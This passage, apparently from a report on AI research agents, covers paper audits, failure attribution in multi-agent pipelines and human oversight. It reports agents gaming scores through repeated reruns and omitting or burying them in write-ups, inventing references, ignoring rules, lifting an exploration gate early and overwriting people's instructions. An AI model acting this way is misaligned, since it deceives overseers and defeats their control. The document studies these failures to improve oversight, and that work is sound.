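Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five AI systems, on five problems in computer systems such as scheduling database transactions. One of the AI systems, ScientistOne, had no invented references among 337, passed score verification in all 12 papers counted, and described its code accurately in 14 of 15. The other four each had serious failures of at least one kind. The worst rates among them were 21 percent of references invented, 42 percent of papers passing score verification, and 20 percent of papers describing their code accurately.

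Part of ScientistOne's advantage comes from its design. It checks its drafts against the evidence before finishing them and discards solutions that appear to break the rules of the task. The audit measures much the same things. The result is therefore good evidence that a system can avoid these faults if its designers aim to, but weaker evidence that its research is better in other ways. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes the system as an experimental research prototype.

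Two of the four checks compare the paper with something outside any model. Score verification uses a fresh run, and the reference check uses a database. The other two checks depend on a language model's reading of the code. Taking the majority of several readings reduces random mistakes but can't correct a misunderstanding that the model repeats every time.

Score verification is the strongest of the four because the scoring program doesn't come from the agent under review. It would catch Kimi Code's random numbers, while rerunning the agent's own script would not. But most research has no official scoring program. Ana would have to set aside some labelled messages that the agents never see and write a short script to score both filters on them.

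She would also have to extend the check to her baseline. The audit reruns only the submitted solution, so it would confirm the new filter's 94 percent but not check the old filter's 91 percent. Meng and colleagues propose a wider standard that covers comparisons. Under it, a claim to beat a baseline by five percent must follow from claims that have their own evidence, but none of the four checks tests this directly. During writing, ScientistOne requires each baseline figure to come from its notes on the literature or be labeled as an estimate. This makes the figure's source clear, but a published figure may still come from different data.

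### What an audit cannot settle

A paper can pass all of these checks and still draw the wrong conclusion. In the experiment with 936 agents, 552 abstracts reported that an effect was not statistically significant, and 68 percent of them treated this as proof that there was no effect, though the numbers may have been correct. Some agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and presented the result as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. The plot could still match the saved data, because the agents' mistake was in interpreting the data. Maier reports that when agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested, so results that can be reproduced may still be seriously misinterpreted.

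The question may also be a poor one. Ana's plan measures the share of messages that each filter sorts correctly, which gives equal weight to letting an advertisement through and sending an exam notice to the spam folder. A filter could gain three points by blocking more spam while losing more of the messages that people need. An audit of the code against the plan would miss this problem because the two agree.

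Catching this before the experiment would take less work, but the reviewer would then have only a text to judge. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests that ability with 1,099 research proposals extracted from ICLR papers, with the results left out. The soundness labels come from the papers' reviewers, who largely agreed with each other. The 12 language models tested were too optimistic with ordinary instructions and too conservative when told to be aggressive. Some disagreement with the labels is to be expected, since they are opinions of reviewers who had seen the results.

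An audit also starts from the submitted material, which may be missing the most important evidence. One of Claude Code's papers, on how data-cleaning steps affect one another, closely resembled an existing study, ShapleyPipe, but neither cited it nor compared results with it. The text-only reviewer gave the paper 5.6 and the reviewers with file access gave it 5.33, both high scores for this collection. Checking the references can show that every cited paper exists, but not that they are the right ones to cite. Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in all three agents, which tended to compare their methods with old baselines even when their own papers mentioned newer ones.

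That was the planner's original mistake in Ana's project. The old filter did score 91 percent, so an auditor would find nothing wrong in the folder.

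## Tracing a failure to the role that caused it

Suppose the university installs the new filter because of Ana's summary, and a month later a colleague shows that another available filter sorts more messages correctly. The project folder holds every plan, script, log and draft and records which agent wrote each one, so everyone agrees on what happened. The planner chose a weak baseline, the executor trained it on 800 messages instead of 8,000, and the reviewer approved the draft. Ana's colleagues still disagree about the cause. One blames the plan, another the script, and a third thinks the reviewer should have caught both mistakes. But they all know that Ana has to answer for the decision, because the university put her in charge of choosing the filter.

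*Traceability* means having records that show which role did what, and from which inputs. *Failure attribution* means naming the role and the step that caused a failure. *Accountability* is the duty of a person or institution to explain a result, correct it and bear the consequences. Ana's project has complete records and a clearly accountable person, but neither is enough to determine which role and step caused the failure.

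### Two rules for naming the cause

Barrak blames a failure on the earliest role whose mistake was never repaired. A program compares each role's answer with the correct one. If the executor's answer was right but the final answer is wrong, the critic is at fault. If the planner's answer was right but the executor made it wrong and the critic didn't fix it, the executor is at fault. If all three answers are wrong, the planner is at fault.

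The *decisive-step rule* comes from Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues released in May 2025. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, assuming that earlier steps stay the same and later ones adapt to the correction.

Under the unrepaired-error rule, the planner is responsible for the failure in Ana's project, because the weak baseline was the first mistake and nobody fixed it. Under the decisive-step rule, responsibility depends on what would have happened if a mistake had been corrected. The draft reported 91 percent for the old filter and 94 percent for the new one, so a correction changes the recommendation only if it raises the baseline score above 94 percent. The table gives three possibilities.

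| | Old filter, trained on all 8,000 messages | Better filter, as the executor would have run it | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 93% | 96% | The planner's choice |
| Case B | 95% | 92% | The executor's script |
| Case C | 93% | 92% | The reviewer's approval |

In case A, a better plan would have been enough, because the executor would not have made the same mistake with a different filter. In case B, the executor would have undertrained any baseline, so correcting the planner's poor choice alone would not have helped. The old filter would have come out ahead if the executor had trained it properly. In case C, correcting either mistake alone would have left the new filter ahead. Only the reviewer could have saved the project in one step, by noticing both problems and sending the draft back. If the reviewer could not open the script, no single role could have prevented the failure,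 so the rule assigns it to nobody.

The unrepaired-error rule attributes the failure to the planner in all three cases because it doesn't take into account what a correction would have achieved. This contributes to one of Barrak's main findings, that the vast majority of failures the pipeline could not recover from began with the planner. On the AGIEval exam questions, the published harm rates imply that executors changed 11 right answers to wrong ones and critics changed 19. The pipelines gave 228 wrong final answers, so the rule must attribute at least 198 of them, or 87 percent, to the planner. A rule that attributed each failure to the last role able to repair the error would attribute all 228 to the critic.

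The planner's share of failures is high partly because it answers first. If three copies of one model answered the questions without seeing each other's work, and all three missed the same ones, the unrepaired-error rule would assign every failure to the planner. Swapping the order of the planner and the executor would then assign those failures to the executor without changing any answers.

Early answers may still matter a great deal. Of the 1,727 questions the planner got right, at least 1,697 also ended with a right answer, which suggests that a better planner would have prevented many failures. But these were probably the easier questions, and the later roles might not keep a correct answer as often on harder ones. One could test this by giving the later roles the correct first answer on the questions the planner missed.

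### How well models find the decisive step

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. The methods tested when the dataset appeared had a language model read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly choose which half contained the error. The best method named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent.

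Successful runs contain errors too, as Pitre and colleagues found, so a judge that spots a mistake still has to decide whether it mattered.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores. Its system first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then marks steps that may violate the task's requirements, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and asks a language model to choose the decisive error from that smaller set. In one run, a search agent retrieved a correct table of films, but a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing two rankings, so the final answer was five shared films instead of six. The system attributed the failure to the second agent's comparison, which matches the human label.

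Deng and colleagues also tested 300 text runs from *Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark with 12,326 failed runs. Its creators replay the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inject an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep the new run only if the error makes it fail. The label for each error therefore comes from an experiment instead of a reader's judgment.

The table shows the results with one language model, GLM-5.2, doing the judging.

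| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: step | Who&When Pro: agent | Who&When Pro: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.7% | 64.3% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Scores depend more on the benchmark than on the method. Reading the whole log at once finds 17.9 percent of the faulty steps on the older benchmark and 69.7 percent on the one with injected errors. Injected errors may be easier to spot than errors an agent makes by itself, and the older benchmark's labels may be less reliable. The score of 80.3 percent is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a natural failure in a research project.

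Newer models do better on the older benchmark even with plain prompts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 50.8 percent of the 63 short logs and 35.7 percent of the 28 long ones. With so few long logs, a single log changes the second figure by almost four points. Some of the progress since 2025 probably comes from better models rather than better attribution methods.

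A dependency map shows where information came from, but not whether the next agent used it correctly. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) adds a check of the handoffs themselves. In the paper's example, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error reached the final answer. The system labels each selected handoff by whether the receiving agent introduced, passed on or repaired an error. These labels raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four sets where the researchers tested them separately. On three of those sets, checking 13 to 23 percent of the handoffs worked at least as well as checking them all.

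This approach suits a research pipeline because its roles already hand off work to each other. In Ana's case, comparing the plan with the script would show that the executor introduced the error in the training data. The weak baseline would be harder to trace because either the planner's sources were misleading or the planner misread them.

*Verifying the Verifiers* let language model judges run code and tests in a sandbox while diagnosing failures on a software engineering benchmark. The best judge agreed with people (0.83) almost as closely as people agreed with each other (0.93), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judges sorted failures by kind, such as separating an agent's mistake from a defect in the task, which is easier than naming the one step among dozens that caused a failure. How much running code helped also depended on the model.

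### Running it again with one step changed

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that to establish what caused a failure, investigators have to restore the run to an earlier point, change only the suspected cause and let the agents continue, because reading the finished log is not enough.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests how well a model can diagnose failed runs. The agents work in a simulated online shop, where they issue refunds, handle recalls and correct the inventory. The diagnosing model reads a failed run and chooses one action to replace. For instance, if the agent calculated a refund from an outdated policy, the replacement might be to open the current policy. The program restores the shop to the moment before the chosen action, makes the replacement and lets the original agent finish the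 task. It does this five times, and another five times with the original action, because an agent may succeed on a second try without any help. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 percentage points on 62 failures. None of the differences between models were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that one model is better than another. There were five failures that no model repaired.

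Canale and Soulis point out that repairing a failure is different from attributing it. The replaced action may come long after the original mistake, and several different replacements might work. A successful repair may be enough for someone who wants to fix the system. But to decide which role to redesign, Ana would also have to test earlier steps to find the first one where a correction works.

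Researchers can change the work an agent inherits instead of changing the agent's actions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, an experiment in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs when each repair started from correct code, but 36.5 percent when they inherited the code left by earlier repairs. In the experiment, 48 percent of the later failures were attributed to the inherited code.

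Replay can also differ from the original run if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored several copies of each. The copies differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 percent of the time, because the saved state left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the problem, since they behaved identically in all 24 states. Once the researchers saved that position as well, every copy matched the original.

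None of these differences changed the final outcome, and the test used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it's unclear how often the problem would mislead a real diagnosis. Models that companies run on their own servers may also give different answers to the same input. In that case, exact replay is impossible, and the practical alternative is to run both the original and the changed version several times and compare their success rates.

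How long replay takes depends on the project. Ana could train a spam filter again in minutes, but a team that spent a week training a large model can't test ten possible causes this way.

### Building records into the pipeline

Replay and careful reading both depend on what the system saved while it ran. Three kinds of record do most of the work.

A version history keeps every earlier version of a file and records which agent made each change and when. Without one, a later update can erase the evidence, as happened in Agon when agents overwrote people's instructions. In Ana's project, a version history would show whether the plan ever specified a different baseline.

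Each role's log should record the context the agent had as well as its actions. If a log shows only that the reviewer approved a draft, nobody can tell whether the reviewer overlooked an error in a script or never received the script. Many logs contain only the agents' output, but the benchmark TraceElephant keeps the context that each agent had at every step, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

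The last kind of record links each claim to the run that produced it. MLflow, a widely used tracking program, can store the settings, measurements and output files of each run under an identifier. If the draft attached that identifier to the 91 percent figure, a reader could open the run and see that the training set had 800 messages.

Linking a claim to its records only helps if the system requires the link. EviBound uses two gates to block claims that lack the required records. Before any code runs, an approval gate checks that the task has properly specified acceptance criteria, such as the files the run must produce. After the run, a verification gate looks it up in MLflow and lets the claim go forward only if the run has an identifier, its status is "finished" and the required files are there. The first gate prevents an agent from deciding afterwards what counts as success, and the second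 prevents it from reporting a run that never happened.

EviBound's test covered only eight tasks. Its second gate checks measured values only when the acceptance criteria require it, so a run that saves a file full of placeholders could still pass. The gates would also have accepted Ana's figure, since the run was real and finished normally. They check where a number came from, but someone still has to judge whether the run was a fair test.

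### Measuring whether a claim can be checked

Rasheed and colleagues argue that most records stop too early. Tools such as MLflow, and the web standard PROV for describing where data came from, record which program ran and what it produced. They do not record why a result supports a particular sentence in the paper. Rasheed and colleagues propose storing a graph in which sources, steps of reasoning and claims are all separate points, joined by links with labels such as "supports" and "contradicts". They suggest four measures of how well a report can be audited:

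- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims with a complete path back to their sources.
- *Provenance soundness* is the share of citations where the source actually supports the claim.
- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- *Audit effort* is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

Ana's summary makes three claims: the old filter scores 91 percent, the new one scores 94 percent, and the new one is the better choice. If the first two can be traced to saved runs but the third has no recorded support, coverage is two thirds. Suppose the third claim then cites both runs and a paper that calls the old filter the standard baseline. Coverage rises to 100 percent, but soundness falls if the paper is from 2015 and doesn't support calling that filter standard today. If the planner also read a newer paper that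 ranked the old filter last, and the summary omits this, contradiction transparency is zero.

The measures have to be read together, because an agent can raise coverage just by adding citations. Contradiction transparency is the hardest to calculate because it requires a list of all conflicts among the sources, including the ones the report left out. A planner that never found the newer paper would have no conflict to disclose. Measuring soundness usually requires a language model to judge whether a source supports a claim, which brings back the problem of shared blind spots.

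Rasheed and colleagues also require that checking a claim take far less effort than producing it, and that a reviewer be able to check it from the report, the graph and the cited sources, without repeating any experiment. This is a sensible goal for a literature review but too narrow for experimental work, because a script that prints invented numbers can have a perfect trail of records.

### Joint causes and missing checks

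Both rules for naming a cause assume there is one to name. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2 percent, and just one expert marked 56.1 percent. Some of these disagreements were about strategy. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept writing code straight away, so they would find the error in different places.

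Ranking the steps by how many experts marked them, as In and colleagues propose, gives a developer a sensible order in which to investigate. But even if three experts marked a step, that doesn't prove that correcting it would have changed the result.

Case C in Ana's project has a joint cause, since success required both a better baseline and a corrected script. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such cases with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. For every order in which the corrections could be made, it measures how much each correction adds to the chance of success, then averages the results. Correcting only the plan or only the script adds nothing, so whichever correction Ana makes second gets all the credit. Averaged over both orders, each mistake receives a share of one half. This is fairer than choosing one mistake arbitrarily, but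 it requires many more reruns, and according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp the method has only been validated on two artificial models.

Other failures have no wrong step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failed runs in which an agent served airline or retail customers. They looked for the first change to the database that made the goal unreachable, and found one in only 66 runs, or 11.1 percent. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have completed the task. By convention, the failure is then labeled at the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end. On three sets of runs with many such failures, a rule that always names the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time.

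The result shows that a high score can come from how people labelled the failures, so any claimed accuracy should be compared with that of a rule that ignores the log's content. Position doesn't explain the better scores on Who&When, where no rule based only on position exceeded 16 percent.

The definition of a decisive step can also change the answer completely. Naagarajan and Streif found that only 7.6 percent of 198 failed software repairs contained a step that put the goal out of reach. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimated the chance of success at different points in 47 other failed repairs by continuing the repair from each point. All 47 were decided before the agent stopped, typically 28 percent of the way through. These findings are compatible because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, so the goal remains reachable in principle even when the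 agent is unlikely to recover.

For research, the second definition is more useful. A weak baseline makes a good study less likely once the code, figures and draft all depend on it, but never impossible, since someone could still replace it on the last day.

A failure caused by a missing check is even harder to trace to one role. No role in Agon had the job of comparing two models' outputs, so there was no faulty comparison to correct. The fix would have been to add a step, which several roles could have taken on. A benchmark that requires each failure to be blamed on one step cannot record that the pipeline's design was at fault. A team investigating a failed project should allow for that conclusion.

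### Long logs and agents' own explanations

The experts in the study by In and colleagues needed about 31 minutes for each of the longer logs, which averaged 33 steps. At that rate, one person would need almost 47 hours to read the log of a research project with 3,000 steps. Few people would do that for a routine failure, so most would rely on a summary or an AI judge.

DeFA divides long logs into segments, and the model reads one segment in full along with summaries of the others. This keeps the text short enough to process, but a summary may leave out the detail that mattered. For example, "Trained the baseline and saved the results" accurately summarizes what Ana's executor did but omits the 800 messages. Automatic checks on specific values, such as the size of the training set, can narrow the search before anyone reads the log.

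Agents' explanations of what went wrong can suggest where to look, but they are more text from the same models, not a record of how those models reached their decisions. Rasheed and colleagues make this point about The AI Scientist's claim of improved efficiency. The logs showed which code ran and what it measured, but not why the system presented a less efficient method as a more efficient one. The graph they propose would store the reasoning behind each claim, but if an agent writes that reasoning, it may be just as unreliable as any other explanation the agent gives.

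In a related result, Zheng, Wu and colleagues found that a model's written diagnosis can leave out useful information the model has processed. They trained a simple classifier to identify the decisive step from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a log. With one small model, Qwen 7B, the classifier was right on 47.6 percent of the short logs, while the model's written answers were right on at most 14.3 percent. The classifier learned from labelled examples, so it may have picked up the labellers' habits as well as knowledge the model had.

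Researchers can test an agent's explanation the same way they test any other suspected cause. Suppose Ana's planner writes that it chose the old filter because a survey called it the strongest available. Ana can run the planning step ten times with the survey in the planner's context and ten times without it. If the planner picks the old filter just as often either way, the survey was probably not the reason.

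## How people can oversee the pipeline

By the time Ana's colleagues argue over which role was at fault, the university has already installed the filter. It would have been better to stop the mistake while the agents were still working.

*Oversight* is a person's ability to notice what the pipeline does, understand it, and change or stop it in time. Any of the three can be missing on its own. Ana might see that the executor trained the old filter on 800 messages but not realise that this was too few. She might realise it only after the university has signed a contract. Or she might be able to stop the project at any moment but not know that she should.

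### Approval without oversight

Suppose Ana's orchestrator sends her the message "Stage complete. Approve?" each time an agent finishes. The message has two buttons and no attachment. She clicks "approve" four times, but the next agent starts without waiting for her answer, which the script writes to a log that nothing else reads.

Ana never sees the plan, so she can't notice the weak baseline. She hasn't opened the script, so she can't understand it. Clicking "reject" would change only the log. Yet the project's records show that a person approved every stage.

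Few real systems are this bad, but an approval step can look sound and still lack one of the three parts. A colleague could test Ana the same way as an auditor, by putting an empty results file in the folder. If she approves the stage as usual, her approval carries no information about the work.

### Four places for a person's judgment

A person can set the question, approve work at handoffs, answer when an agent asks for help, or review the final paper. The table shows what each would let Ana catch.

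| When Ana decides | What she could still catch | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Before the planner starts | A poor question or the wrong measure of success | A few sentences, plus the thought behind them |
| At each handoff | The weak baseline, if she reads the plan; the 800 messages, if she opens the script | Minutes to hours each time, while the agents wait |
| When an agent asks | Problems that an agent already suspects | Little, if the questions are rare and clear |
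| After the last role | Claims that don't fit the files, and earlier mistakes that she can recognise | The longest review, and a new experiment if the old one is unsound |

The one or two sentences that set the research area at the start can have a large effect. In the development runs for *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the kind of research that resulted shifted with them. Ana could use these sentences to explain that losing an exam notice is worse than letting an advertisement through.

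Even with a good question, however, an agent can do poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that experts had submitted to NeurIPS. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for the model and additional computing for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version, and both reviewers recommended rejection, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The questions had been good enough for the experts' own research, so the problem was how the agents pursued them.

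A person who reviews work at a handoff before approving it can catch a mistake before later agents build on it. For example, Ana could read the one-page plan and ask a colleague whether the baseline is a good one, while correcting it still means editing a line.

The time needed for human oversight depends on the number of handoffs. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline with 23 stages. If a person spent 15 minutes approving each one, the approvals would take almost six hours, and the agents would also sit idle whenever that person was unavailable. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) notes that many systems take hours for each research cycle, which is too slow for a researcher to guide them as they work. It proposes cycles that take minutes, with human checkpoints at selected stages. Shorter cycles reduce the researcher's waiting time, but the researcher also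 has to make the next decision sooner.

Letting the agents ask for help could save most of this time. AutoResearchClaw's SmartPause feature estimates the system's uncertainty at each stage and consults the researcher when uncertainty is high. In *pAI/MSc*, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) aim to turn a researcher's hypothesis into a paper with at most ten human interventions, compared with the thousand or so prompts they had often needed before. Their system is supposed to stop and ask for direction when it judges that further rounds would add little. Earlier versions often kept going, and the extra editing sometimes made the work worse.

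But an agent can only ask about what it is uncertain about. Ana's planner was confident in its baseline, so it would not have asked. SmartPause also adjusts its threshold so that it pauses more often at stages where the researcher overrules it and less often where the researcher usually approves. If Ana approved ten plans without reading them, the system would learn to stop showing her plans. A few pauses that the system can't remove, at stages chosen at random, would guard against this.

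At the end, a person can delete a claim that the evidence doesn't support, but can't supply evidence that nobody collected.

### Experiments on human guidance

Kong and colleagues conclude from their survey that people should govern the work and keep responsibility for the judgments made in it. The experiments that compare different amounts of human involvement are small, and some involve no people.

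*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) used real researchers. In the autonomous mode, a person supplied an idea and the agents did the rest. In the co-pilot mode, a researcher checked the work at the end of each phase and either let the agents continue or had them repeat the phase with notes. Outside reviewers gave the autonomous papers an average of 3.8 out of 10 and the co-pilot papers 4.38, both below the 5.85 average for accepted NeurIPS papers.

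The researchers' guidance mostly improved the papers' quality and soundness, while the scores for significance and contribution hardly changed. Some participants found it difficult to get the agents to do exactly what they had in mind. The comparison is weak because each researcher guided only two papers and, judging by the averages, about four researchers took part. The models also date from 2024.

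Liu and colleagues compared seven modes of intervention on the same ten machine learning topics. Full-Auto ran without any input. The other modes added input at different stages:

- Gate-Only covered the choice of literature, the experiment's design and the final quality check.
- Pre-Experiment covered the literature, the hypotheses and the design.
- Post-Experiment covered the analysis, the draft and the final check.
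- CoPilot covered all six of the stages in Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment, and could also pause elsewhere.
- Thorough covered eight boundaries between phases.
- Step-by-Step covered all 23 stages, mostly with simple approvals.

The table gives each mode's average quality score out of 10 and the number of topics that led to an acceptable paper, one that scored at least 5. Liu and colleagues report acceptance as a share of valid papers, but the last column here counts a run without a valid paper as a failure.

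| Mode | Stages covered | Average score of valid papers | Acceptable papers from 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | 0 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Pre-Experiment | 3 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | 3 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Gate-Only | 3 | 5.03 | 5 |
| CoPilot | 6 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | 8 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | 23 | 5.19 | 5 |

Neither early nor late input helped much alone, but the two together did well. On one topic, early guidance cut an experiment from 240 combinations of settings to a feasible 60. Late guidance kept the claims within the results, but four of the ten Post-Experiment runs ended without a valid paper, usually because the experiments had produced nothing usable to write about.

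Liu and colleagues scripted the interventions in advance, and no live researcher took part. The results therefore show where good advice helps when someone has it to give, but not whether a researcher would have spotted the problem, how long that would have taken, or whether the researcher would have stayed alert through 23 approvals.

On one topic, the choice of method for testing models on small datasets, all eight methods in the Full-Auto run produced exactly the same result, an error of zero. The system's automatic checks flagged this, but the system continued and wrote the paper. The paper passed the system's number check because the zeros were in the logs. In the CoPilot run, the script told the agents to check that the methods gave different results, and the final paper had a real comparison. A live researcher would have had to think of that instruction, or at least see the warning.

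The poor result for Step-by-Step is also hard to interpret. It covered every stage that CoPilot did and, according to the paper, received the same input at those stages. Liu and colleagues think the routine approvals at the other stages "add noise without information". Tiredness can't be the reason, because the approvals came from a script. CoPilot's additional pauses may have helped, or the difference may be partly chance, since it is only seven acceptable papers against five. The paper also gives conflicting counts of the interventions, 6 and 19 for CoPilot and 23 and 29 for Step-by-Step.

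In *PaperClaw* (2026), a person gave continuous feedback on a draft, and the system reran only the stages that the feedback affected. An automated judging setup gave the resulting paper 7.0, the same score as a fully autonomous paper on a different topic. A third draft, from an autonomous run that stalled before measuring anything, scored 3.0. *PaperClaw* concludes that human steering mainly improves the weakest runs. This is plausible, but the stalled run's low score doesn't show that human steering would have improved it.

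### Is a person at the last gate enough?

Having Ana approve the result before anyone uses it makes her pipeline safe only if she sees the relevant facts, has time to study them, knows enough to judge them, and gets her way when she objects. People often cite this kind of approval when they defend an automated pipeline.

#### Seeing the relevant facts

The reporter decides what Ana sees. It turned a two-page draft into one paragraph, and it could leave out the training set's size without writing anything false.

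Agents do leave out facts of this kind. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique comparable to a recent human one that they had never seen. Sol's technique achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

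Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance alone would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only briefly and only for some measures, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", but people had to check every result before relying on it.

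Kirgis and colleagues read the code and the raw model outputs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents even dropped their more attractive claims when early tests went badly. But the papers were so hard to read that the experts struggled to find the important parts. One expert called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", and the other wrote that it was "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important". The team had asked for more accessible rewrites of both papers. One paper had no figures in its main text, compared with 15 in the experts' own version.

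Readers can therefore miss a fact because the report omits it or buries it. These experiments are indirect evidence about a separate reporter role, because the same agent ran each project and wrote it up. A separate reporter that read the logs might restore some of what the author left out. If it read only the draft, it could not disclose a rerun that the draft never mentioned, and it might drop caveats that the draft included.

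Ana can rely less on the reporter by using a short script, which could attach certain facts to every summary: the number of training runs, the size of each training set and the reviewer's objections, word for word. A run count would have made the repeated attempts in Epoch AI's test much harder to miss. The script can't identify which of these facts matter, so the list has to stay short enough for her to read.

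#### Having the time

Agents can produce research much faster than people can check it. For *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira of Purdue University gave groups of coding agents a scope and access to papers and tools, and told them to keep making progress. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, drafts and proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months.

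The people who checked part of the work found no major scientific error in it. How strong this is as evidence about the rest depends on how they chose that part and how large it was. If 25 of 100 papers contain a serious error, someone who checks ten at random still has about a 5 percent chance of finding no serious error.

The gap is just as wide for complete papers. FARS took 228 hours to produce its 100 papers, and a reviewer who spent one working day on each would need about five months. Even a day may not be enough. Kirgis and colleagues say an expert needs days to grade a paper in depth, which is one reason they studied only two papers.

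Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech ran the survey of 637 scientists that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of that time on checking. They may still have saved time overall, since someone who saves ten hours and spends three of them checking still gains seven. But the survey measured how long people spent checking, and some may have needed to spend longer.

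Automated checks reduce the load on human overseers where the work allows them, as when a proof assistant verified proofs in the Purdue experiment. Better models may also reduce the load, but they haven't removed it yet. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models tested on tasks from Epoch AI's own work met its standard for employees.

#### Having the expertise

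The experts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had spent months on the same questions as the agents. One of them could see that an agent's paper largely repeated earlier work, and that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success. Ana knows what the university needs from its email, but she may not know which spam filters count as strong.

An AI reviewer can help her with this up to a point. The agents' own final reviews raised many of the experts' objections. In one project, both the expert and the AI reviewer noted that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. But the AI reviews listed the fatal problems among many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight, so a reader still has to know which objections are fatal.

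An overall AI score is even less useful to someone who lacks expertise. In Agent Laboratory, the automated reviewer gave the autonomous papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, above the average for accepted NeurIPS papers, while people gave them 3.8. If Ana had relied on the automated score, she would have thought the work was ready for a leading conference.

#### Being obeyed

Ana can always refuse to recommend the new filter at the last gate, as long as no script installs it without her. Getting the agents to fix the study is harder. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek outside reviews and how long the paper could be. Both papers the agents wrote exceeded the nine-page limit. When a review criticized the basis of a study, the agents usually narrowed the claims and added caveats instead of changing the approach.

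The researchers had also tried to enforce one of these rules with a gate that kept the agent from writing the paper until it had explored for 48 hours. They added the gate because earlier agents had settled on an approach too soon. But a second agent could lift it if it judged the exploration sufficient. In one project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

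People have even less control when agents can overwrite an instruction, as happened in Agon. Ana's objections should therefore be kept in a file that the agents can read but not edit, and only she should be able to lift a block. The agents may still satisfy the wording of an objection but miss its point, so she has to check the revised work.

### Setting budgets instead of tasks

With thousands of agents, nobody can approve every handoff or read every paper. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) proposes that people decide which kinds of work to fund and let the agents choose the projects.

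One person, called the mayor, controls a shared pool of computing credit. The mayor sends selected groups of agents a call for proposals with a brief, a budget and a time horizon. Agents acting as principal investigators decide whether to propose a project, and can decline with a written argument. Three AI judges separately score each proposal for method, value and boldness. The best proposals receive grants within the call's budget, and each funded investigator directs a team of about a hundred agents. The mayor can rewrite the judges' instructions or add grades, but does not assign tasks.

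Asaria and colleagues have run such a society with about 10,000 agents. Over several funding calls, the agents submitted about 150 proposals and received a few tens of grants. No human had to act between the opening of a call and the first results.

The mayor's first aim was to improve the initial training of language models. One group reported that enlarging a small trained model took about 30 percent less computing than training a large one from scratch to the same quality. Several other groups tested the underlying claim without exchanging messages, and they did not all agree. The mayor then opened a new call to settle the question.

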